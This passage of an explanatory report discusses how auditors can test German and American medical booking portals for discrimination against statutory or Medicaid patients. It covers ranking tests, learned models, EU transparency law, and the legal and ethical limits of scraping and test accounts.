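| D | 12 | 39 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 20 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| G | 30 | 30 | 7 | 5 |
| H | 40 | 40 | 8 | 8 |

In the private search, A to D have an average place of 2.75 and E to H an average of 6.25, although the portal does not favour either group. As in the earlier comparison of waiting times, grouping practices by whether the private date comes first puts the short private waits in one group. In Berlin, private patients waited about 25 days less in that group than in the other, so sorting by date would place the two groups far apart.

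In the statutory search, both groups in the example have an average position of 4.5. In Berlin, the practices with equal dates might have ranked higher in that search, because their statutory waits were shorter. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer used only the positions from the private search. Repeating their analysis for the statutory search would show whether practices with equal dates rank lower there too.

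The study interprets the correlation as a sign that Doctolib favors early appointments, but cautions that it does not establish causation. Appointment date cannot be the only factor, because vzbv's 2025 check found that Doctolib placed some doctors without any free slots above others who had them. One of the other factors could still be a penalty for equal treatment, but the 58-place gap is not evidence of one.

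### What remains of the concern about amplification

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer worry that the ranking reinforces unequal access even if Doctolib never intended it to. Practices that offer private patients early dates become more visible and attract more of them, which gives the practices more reason to keep offering early dates.

Despite this criticism, sorting practices by their first free date can reward them for reserving slots for private patients, even if the ranking doesn't use insurance as a criterion. A practice that opened a slot on day 3 to everyone would at first rank as high in the private search as if it had reserved the slot, and higher in the statutory search. But a statutory patient might book the slot within the hour, and the practice's first free date would go back to day 30. A slot reserved for private patients, who are fewer, will probably stay free for longer and keep the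 practice near the top of their results.

The strength of this reward depends on how many more bookings a high position brings, which the Berlin study did not measure. An auditor could follow practices over time and check whether those that start reserving slots rise in the private results, and whether private patients then book these practices' slots faster.

Kreuzenbeck and Angerer suggest insurance-neutral ranking criteria as a possible safeguard. One version would sort everyone's results by the first date open to patients with either type of insurance. That would remove the ranking advantage of reserving slots for one group, but private patients would have to look further down the list to find their earliest appointment.

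### Tests that separate the sources

A good first step is to compare the same practice's slots on two portals and on its own website. If a Friday slot is open only to privately insured patients on all three, the practice has almost certainly set the restriction. If the slot is restricted on Doctolib but open to everyone on Jameda, the cause may be Doctolib's filter, or the practice may have chosen different settings for each portal. The practice's website is a less independent check when its booking button opens the same portal's software, but it still helps because it bypasses the portal's search results and their ranking.

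Availability can also differ between channels for reasons unrelated to insurance. Zocdoc lets doctors cap what they spend each month on bookings by new patients, according to HHS OIG's *OIG Advisory Opinion No. 23-04* (2023). Once a doctor reaches the cap, Zocdoc removes the doctor from its search results until the month ends, though existing patients can still book. Zocdoc charges nothing for bookings through the doctor's own website, so the same doctor may still have slots there. An auditor who compares the two channels late in the month could wrongly conclude that a doctor missing from Zocdoc's search results has no open appointments.

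To test the ranking, the auditor pairs listings in the same specialty, at a similar distance and with the same first private date, where only one of the two also offers that date to statutory patients. If this difference does not affect the ranking, each listing in a pair is equally likely to appear higher. With 30 independent pairs, a split of 21 to 9 or wider would then occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. The Berlin team already has the dates and positions for this test and may have enough listings.

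Repeating an identical search shows how much the order of results changes when the patient's details do not. Doctolib's results change hourly, so an auditor should run the same search for a privately insured patient several times within an hour and again in later hours. If a typical listing moves 40 places between these searches, its position in any one of them means little. An average over many listings is more reliable, provided the auditor records appointment dates and positions at the same time.

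The most direct evidence comes from the practice. A screenshot of the settings shows whether staff have restricted the visit type, and a record of changes would show when they did so. Better still, a cooperating practice can open the visit type to everyone while the auditor repeats the paired test. If the gap disappears, the setting caused it; otherwise, the auditor should look at the portal.

### Why consistent results do not rule out a learned model

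Once trained, a learned model is usually a fixed formula, so it returns the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs, just as a hand-written rule does. Erratic results don't prove that a portal uses a model, since hourly reordering and random experiments also cause them.

Suppose a model estimates the value of a booking by multiplying the fee by the chance that the patient will come, and shows a scarce slot only if that value is at least 60 euros. If the fee is 100 euros for a private patient and 50 euros for a statutory patient, and each has an 80 percent chance of coming, their bookings are worth 80 and 40 euros. The model will always show the slot to the private patient and never to the statutory patient, as if a receptionist had ticked "private only".

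Changing the patient's other details would not expose this model, because even a statutory patient who is certain to come is worth only 50 euros, which is below the threshold. If the threshold were 42 euros, a statutory patient with a 90 percent chance of coming (worth 45 euros) would see the slot, but one with an 80 percent chance (worth 40 euros) would not. The auditor could then find differences between statutory patients by varying details that might predict attendance, such as postcode or past cancellations.

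Such differences would suggest a learned model, although someone could also have written a rule about postcodes by hand. If there are none, a model is still possible. Only records from the practice or portal, such as the list of inputs and the training data, can confirm whether a model is used.

### What Zocdoc's learned ranking does

Zocdoc uses machine learning to order its search results. According to HHS OIG, the algorithm uses more than 180 criteria about patients and doctors, including location, time of search, reason for the visit and star ratings. None has a fixed weight. The algorithm learns from clicks and bookings which kinds of doctors patients prefer after a given search. For example, if patients tend to choose doctors within five miles, a doctor with an appointment at a nearby office will rise in the results, then fall a week later if the only appointments left are at a more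 distant office.

This model ranks doctors for patients and does not rank patients by how much their insurance pays. Zocdoc has little direct reason to rank patients that way, because its booking fee does not depend on the patient's insurance. Doctors also cannot set a spending cap for Medicaid patients alone.

According to the opinion, Zocdoc planned to show different results to different insurance groups. Doctors who had reached their spending cap would disappear from the results of new patients with commercial insurance. Patients who had federal coverage or did not state their insurance would still see these doctors, marked as having no availability, with a button to request an alert. New patients in both groups would be unable to book them. If Zocdoc carried out this plan, an auditor would find more doctors listed for Medicaid patients than for commercially insured patients, but the rule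 would not create a difference in bookable slots.

The plan also shows how a model can learn a rule that its owner has promised not to use. Zocdoc certified that, for the patients who would still see capped doctors, it would not rank doctors by whether they had a cap. But the algorithm would learn from how often patients interacted with capped doctors, and might rank those doctors lower if patients avoided them. Zocdoc did not know whether this would happen. HHS OIG warned that routinely ranking them lower would contradict the certification.

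All these facts come from Zocdoc, and HHS OIG did not investigate them independently. OIG also noted that parts of the service may have differed from the description in the 2019 opinion. An auditor should therefore test a company's account of its algorithm.

None of this evidence documents a booking portal that uses a learned model to rank patients by insurance payment, though the Berlin study and vzbv's checks could not have identified one from the results on the screen. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer mention that portals could use machine learning to enforce discriminatory rules, but they did not find a case of this.

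### What the portals tell patients about ranking

The portals' public explanations are much less detailed than the American legal opinion. vzbv quotes Doctolib as saying that it reviews its ranking parameters every day, but the quoted passage does not name them. At the time of the 2025 check, Doctolib had no sorting function, so patients could not choose a different order. Kreuzenbeck and Angerer call the ranking algorithms opaque. Practices pay Doctolib a monthly fee, but neither source shows that they can pay extra for a higher position.

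Jameda sorts by "relevance" unless the patient chooses to sort by reviews. Its explanation, which vzbv quotes, lists reviews, availability and whether the doctor has a free or premium profile as factors, so payment can affect a doctor's position. Some of the first results were also labeled as advertisements. vzbv complains that patients cannot tell how the factors work in practice. If practices that favor private patients buy premium profiles more often, they will rank higher even if Jameda ignores insurance. To avoid this possible source of error, auditors should match pairs of Jameda listings on profile type as well as date.

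On its information page for AI systems, Zocdoc does not explain how the portal orders its results. According to HHS OIG, doctors can buy sponsored results at the top or side of the page, partly by bidding on search terms such as "back pain". Zocdoc certified that it labels these advertisements clearly and that their price does not depend on the patient's insurance.

### What EU law requires portals to explain

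Several EU laws require online platforms to explain their rankings, and they probably cover commercial booking portals. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 protects businesses that sell through a platform, here the doctors. It requires the platform's terms to state the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. If businesses can pay to improve their position, the terms must also explain how payment affects it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing this regulation, so an auditor should check which provisions still apply.

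The directive on unfair commercial practices requires sites to give patients similar information. A site that lets consumers search offers from different traders must explain the main ranking parameters and their relative importance in a section easily reached from the results page. It must also clearly disclose any advertisement or payment for a higher position. The Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to describe in plain language the main parameters of their recommendation systems, including those that order search results.

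The Digital Markets Act goes further and requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking, but only from the very large companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Doctolib and Jameda are far smaller than those companies.

None of these laws requires a portal to publish its algorithm or explain an individual patient's results. A portal could name "availability" as a main parameter without saying whether it means the first private date, the first statutory date or the number of free slots. The ranking duties also do not cover a practice's decision to close a slot to statutory patients. An auditor can still use these duties by asking a cooperating practice for its copy of the portal's terms and testing whether the results match.

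## Legal, ethical and practical limits of scraping and test accounts

An auditor who opens a doctor's public page in a browser is doing what any patient does. A program that opens the same page every six hours adds to the load on the portal's servers and may break its terms of use. An auditor who opens an account for an invented patient makes a false statement to the company, whose terms may forbid it. The legal risk rises with each of these steps, so it makes sense to automate only the checks that must be repeated and to open accounts only for screens that require them.

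### American law on access to computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue. If breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorized access, creating a fake patient profile could be a federal crime.

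The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) made that reading much harder to defend. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he could use for work. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because liability depends on whether the "gates" to that part of the system are up or down for the user, not on the user's purpose. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can count too. The decision therefore does not settle whether automated visits violate the CFAA when a portal's terms forbid them but its pages load for everyone.

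The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had already considered test accounts in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). The computer scientists Alan Mislove and Christopher Wilson wanted to find out whether hiring websites ranked candidates by race or gender. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and job postings, which the sites' terms prohibited. The court decided that breaking such terms is not a crime under the CFAA. It reasoned that terms are long and changeable, and that enforcing them through criminal law would let every website define its own crimes. Under the court's reading, a user has to bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password check, to commit the crime, and logging in to a test account with its own password does not bypass one.

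The law firm ZwillGen's *Alternative Data* (2020) notes that courts outside the District of Columbia do not have to follow this decision. Wilson had once used borrowed business information to get into the site CareerBuilder, but the court did not decide whether using false or borrowed credentials of that kind would violate the CFAA. This matters for American booking portals because an insurance member number is a similar credential, so an auditor should not invent or borrow one.

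The best-known case on automated reading concerns hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of them to employers. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that "without authorization" makes little sense for pages anyone can open. But the court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it only had to find that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about the law.

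hiQ then did badly on contract law. In November 2022 the trial court ruled that LinkedIn could enforce its bans on scraping and fake profiles as a contract, according to Morgan Lewis' *LinkedIn v. hiQ* (2022). Other law firms describe the ruling differently. Proskauer (2022) reports that hiQ breached the agreement both by scraping and through contractors who logged in for it. Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*, from a firm that had represented hiQ, stresses that the court granted judgment only on the contractors' fake accounts. Both accounts can be right, because hiQ could still argue that LinkedIn had given up its right to object to the scraping. The companies settled that December, and hiQ accepted a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

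A contract binds only those who agree to it. The Ninth Circuit noted that LinkedIn had not explained how it could enforce its user agreement after ending hiQ's membership. Reading pages while logged out is therefore safer than reading them from an account, although a portal may argue that visitors accept its terms by using the site.

In a lawsuit under the CFAA, the portal's operator would also have to show technological harm, such as corrupted files or the cost of repairing a system. In January 2025, a federal judge in Delaware overturned a jury verdict against Booking.com because the airline Ryanair had not proved the required loss of $5,000. A small, slow audit is unlikely to cause a loss that large, though it might if it crashed a server.

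### European law on doctors' data and databases

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about any identifiable person, even if it is professional and already public. A record that a named doctor offers private patients an appointment on Friday and statutory patients one in six weeks is therefore personal data. An auditor can still collect it but needs a legal basis, most likely "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the purpose of the audit against the doctor's interests. The auditor would also normally have to inform the doctors. The GDPR makes an exception if this would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research, and warning doctors before a paired test would probably impair it that much.

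German courts have weighed similar interests. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice refused to make the portal Jameda delete a doctor's profile, because the public's interest in the information outweighed his objection. In 2018 it ruled for another doctor, on whose profile Jameda had advertised paying competitors. Both cases predate the GDPR and concern a portal rather than an audit, but they suggest that a neutral purpose would strengthen an auditor's case.

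Kreuzenbeck and Angerer write that their Berlin study involved no physician data and that they reported no provider names. Yet they recorded the name of every listing and, in some specialties, the address. Where a listing names a doctor, the record is personal data even if it is never published. The team may well have had a valid legal basis, but they do not state one in their ethics statement. Replacing the names with codes would make the dataset safer to share.

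EU law may protect the portal as a database. If a database took substantial investment to compile, its owner can object to someone copying a substantial part of it or systematically copying small parts. Recording a whole city's slots every six hours might count as such copying. However, the EU Court of Justice held in *CV-Online Latvia* (2021) that the copying must also threaten the owner's chance of recovering the investment. An audit that publishes average waits is unlikely to do that.

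A 2019 directive also lets universities and other research organizations copy databases for automated analysis if they have lawful access, and a portal cannot remove this right through its terms. vzbv, as a consumer federation, probably does not count as a research organization, so it would have to rely on a more general exception, which website owners can opt out of. If a database has no special protection, its owner can still restrict copying by contract, as the Court of Justice decided in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015).

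The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from very large platforms, which are those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 29, 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for internal data under detailed rules. The Commission's list at the end of 2025 included Booking.com but no medical booking portal, and researchers cannot use this right against a portal unless the Commission designates it. Doctolib claims 20 million users in Germany, but this figure is not enough to tell whether it could reach the threshold, because it also operates in France and the law counts active users across the EU.

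### What a test costs patients, doctors and the portal

The Berlin team and vzbv both stopped before the final confirmation, so neither German test took an appointment from anyone. Completing a booking would be much harder to justify, because a patient might need the slot, and others might not find it in time after the auditor cancels.

An unfinished booking may also keep patients from taking a slot if the portal holds it while the form is open. If each hold lasts ten minutes and patients book at each listing on average once every two hours, the chance that someone books there during a hold is about 8 percent. Testing 400 listings under two profiles would then overlap with about 64 real bookings, and repeating the test every six hours for four weeks would overlap with about 7,200. Most of those patients would probably have chosen another slot anyway, but the larger number is a good reason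 to repeat only the search and to open the form for a small sample.

The burden on the website depends on how often the auditor checks it. The plan to check every six hours requires about two queries a minute if they are spread evenly, while checking every five minutes requires almost three a second. According to the Ninth Circuit, LinkedIn blocked about 95 million automated attempts a day around 2018. A booking portal is smaller and may be affected by far less traffic. An auditor should slow down or stop if pages load slowly, since a patient may be trying to book.

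Kreuzenbeck and Angerer did not apply for ethics approval. They argue that the study was observational, used public booking information and had no human participants, and that it matched none of the cases for which the German Research Foundation's guidelines require a review. This is reasonable for the risk to patients but less convincing for doctors, whose commercial decisions were studied even though nobody spoke to them. Wilson, by contrast, had obtained approval from his university's review board for his planned tests of hiring websites. A short independent review would have taken the Berlin team little effort, and reviewers could have asked how to store doctors' names and what to do if a test booking went through by mistake.

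### Is the deception justified?

Auditors deceive because a practice or portal that knew about the test could change its behavior. Researchers have long uncovered discrimination in housing and jobs by sending applicants who differ in one protected trait. In an earlier opinion in the Sandvig case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2018) compared false online profiles to this method. The ACLU (2020), an American civil liberties group, argued to the Supreme Court that such tests are necessary online too and that restrictive terms of service discourage them.

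The objections are that doctors have not consented, that the auditor may break a contract, and that fake users make a service less trustworthy for everyone. A failed query could also make a doctor wrongly appear to favor private patients, and publishing a list of names could then harm that doctor.

A portal test involves less deception than a telephone audit, in which a receptionist spends time on a patient who doesn't exist. Selecting "private" in a public search filter is barely deceptive, since anyone may view those results. The Berlin team also based its accounts on real people, so the main untruth was the false insurance status each account gave in at least one of the two rounds.

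The case for deception is strong when the auditor only views available slots and doesn't name practices in the results, but it weakens once a practice receives a booking. Mislove and Wilson planned to state in each fictitious job posting and profile that it was not real, to protect real applicants and employers. A booking auditor can't do the same without revealing the test, which makes it more important that no test booking reaches a practice. Before naming a practice, an auditor should ask it for an explanation.

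### Member numbers, apps and blocked visits

Some bookings require a real insurance number. In a live eligibility check, software sends the patient's details to the insurer, which reports whether the coverage is active. An invented patient will fail this check, however carefully the auditor has matched the profiles.

The best available evidence of how often test bookings fail for lack of an insurance number comes from phone calls rather than portals. Gadey and Jiang's *Access to primary care more difficult for Medicaid patients* reports that in the 2012–13 round of the American ten-state audit, which made more than 12,000 calls, over 11 percent of the bookings could not be completed for this reason. The researchers did not think this had significantly changed their results.

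Requiring a number to continue could change an audit's results if one group has to give it more often. Suppose 60 percent of listings would accept either patient, but the number check stops 5 percent of commercial tests and 20 percent of Medicaid tests at random. An auditor who counts the stopped tests as refusals would record acceptance rates of 57 percent for the commercial patient and 48 percent for the Medicaid patient, a gap of 9 points where none exists. The auditor should therefore record stopped tests as a separate outcome, "could not be completed", and report how often it occurred under each profile.

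This is less of a problem in Germany, where patients can usually see dates after stating only their type of insurance. An app may add another barrier, because it can show slots or ask questions that the website does not. Testing only the website also gives no evidence about practices that take bookings only through an app.

Portals may also block automated visitors. LinkedIn, for example, monitored its site for activity that did not seem human, slowed or blocked suspicious IP addresses, and kept a list of addresses used for large-scale scraping. On a booking portal, a blocked program might receive an empty page and wrongly record that no appointments were available.

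If the portal blocks the program, the auditor has reason to stop it and ask for permission, or to continue with a smaller manual test if the terms allow one. Getting around the block could expose the auditor to new legal claims. Farella Braun + Martel note that platforms have begun to sue scrapers under the American law against circumventing technical protections, and Google made such a claim against the scraping company SerpApi in December 2025.

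### Volunteers, regulators and platform logs

Other sources of data can show what happens behind these barriers.

| Source | What it can show that an outside test cannot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insured volunteers | Results after a real eligibility check, and whether the practice honors the booking | Volunteers differ in more than insurance |
| Inspection by a regulator | Practice settings, contracts and internal instructions | The regulator needs legal powers and staff |
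| Platform logs | What every patient saw and booked, to the second | The company usually controls access |

Volunteers can take screenshots while looking for appointments they need, so they do not book slots under false pretenses. Some will also discover after booking that the practice won't treat them under their insurance. To make a fair comparison, a researcher could ask a statutory and a private patient of similar age to open the same listing at the same time. It is better for volunteers to run the searches themselves than to share their passwords, because Farella Braun + Martel describe collecting data with a user's credentials and permission as a legal gray area. Screenshots may reveal an illness, so volunteers should be able to remove details before donating the screenshots.

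In the EU, patients can also ask a portal for a copy of their personal data and donate it. The copy should contain their past bookings but might not include slots they saw and did not choose, or slots the portal never showed them. It is therefore more useful for studying actual waits than for finding a filtering rule.

A regulator with the power to demand records could settle questions that outsiders can only answer indirectly. It could inspect a practice's settings without the practice's cooperation, and might learn from internal messages why staff had reserved slots for private patients. Outside tests would still help the regulator choose which practices to inspect, since checking the settings of thousands would take a long time.

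Platform logs could show how many people a rule affects, whereas an audit counts a listing with a 30-day gap once, whether ten statutory patients searched there last month or a thousand. Logs could also show what those patients did next and which slots opened and disappeared between an auditor's visits. But they would not include phone bookings, and a company that selects which logs to release could leave out the most damaging ones.

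An inspector with access to the portal's system could rerun a stored search on a copy of the calendar, changing only the insurance. Both results would reflect the calendar at the same moment, and the test would not require a false account or hold a slot that a patient could book.
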